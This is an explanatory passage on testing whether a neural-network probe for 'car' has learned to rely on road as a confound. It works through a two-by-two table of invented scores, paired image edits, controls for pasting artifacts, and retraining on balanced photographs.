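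The third and fourth checks together give a two-by-two table. Suppose that the image for a car probe shows road. The researcher collects photographs with and without cars and edits each one to produce a version with road and a version without. The numbers below are invented average scores before the sigmoid, and the probe answers "car" if the score is above 0:

| | No road | Road |
|---|---|---|
| No car | −4 | 1 |
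| Car | −1 | 4 |

Adding a road raises the probe's score by 5, whether or not there is a car, while adding a car raises it by only 3. The probe has learned something about cars, but it classifies an empty road as a car and misses a car without a road.

Both edits are necessary because the road's effect may depend on whether a car is present. Suppose the score for an empty road were −4 instead of 1. Adding a road to photographs without cars would then leave the score unchanged, and a researcher who made only this edit would conclude that the probe doesn't rely on roads. But removing the road from photographs with cars would still lower the score from 4 to −1, so the probe would miss cars in showrooms. The score could also fall because the network itself recognises cars less well in unusual places.

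The editing needs a control too. If pasting a strip of carpet into the photographs without cars or roads raises their average score from −4 to −3, then about 1 of the 5 points may come from the pasting. As a control for the other edit, the researcher can cover an equally large area that contains neither car nor road. Unedited photographs of showrooms and empty motorways have no cut edges, but showrooms differ from streets in lighting and much else, so it is best to use both edited and unedited photographs.

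If the road affects the score, the researcher can train a new probe on equal numbers of all four kinds of photograph, then fill in the table again using new photographs. If the road still affects the score after training on many more examples, cars and roads may be entangled in the layer.
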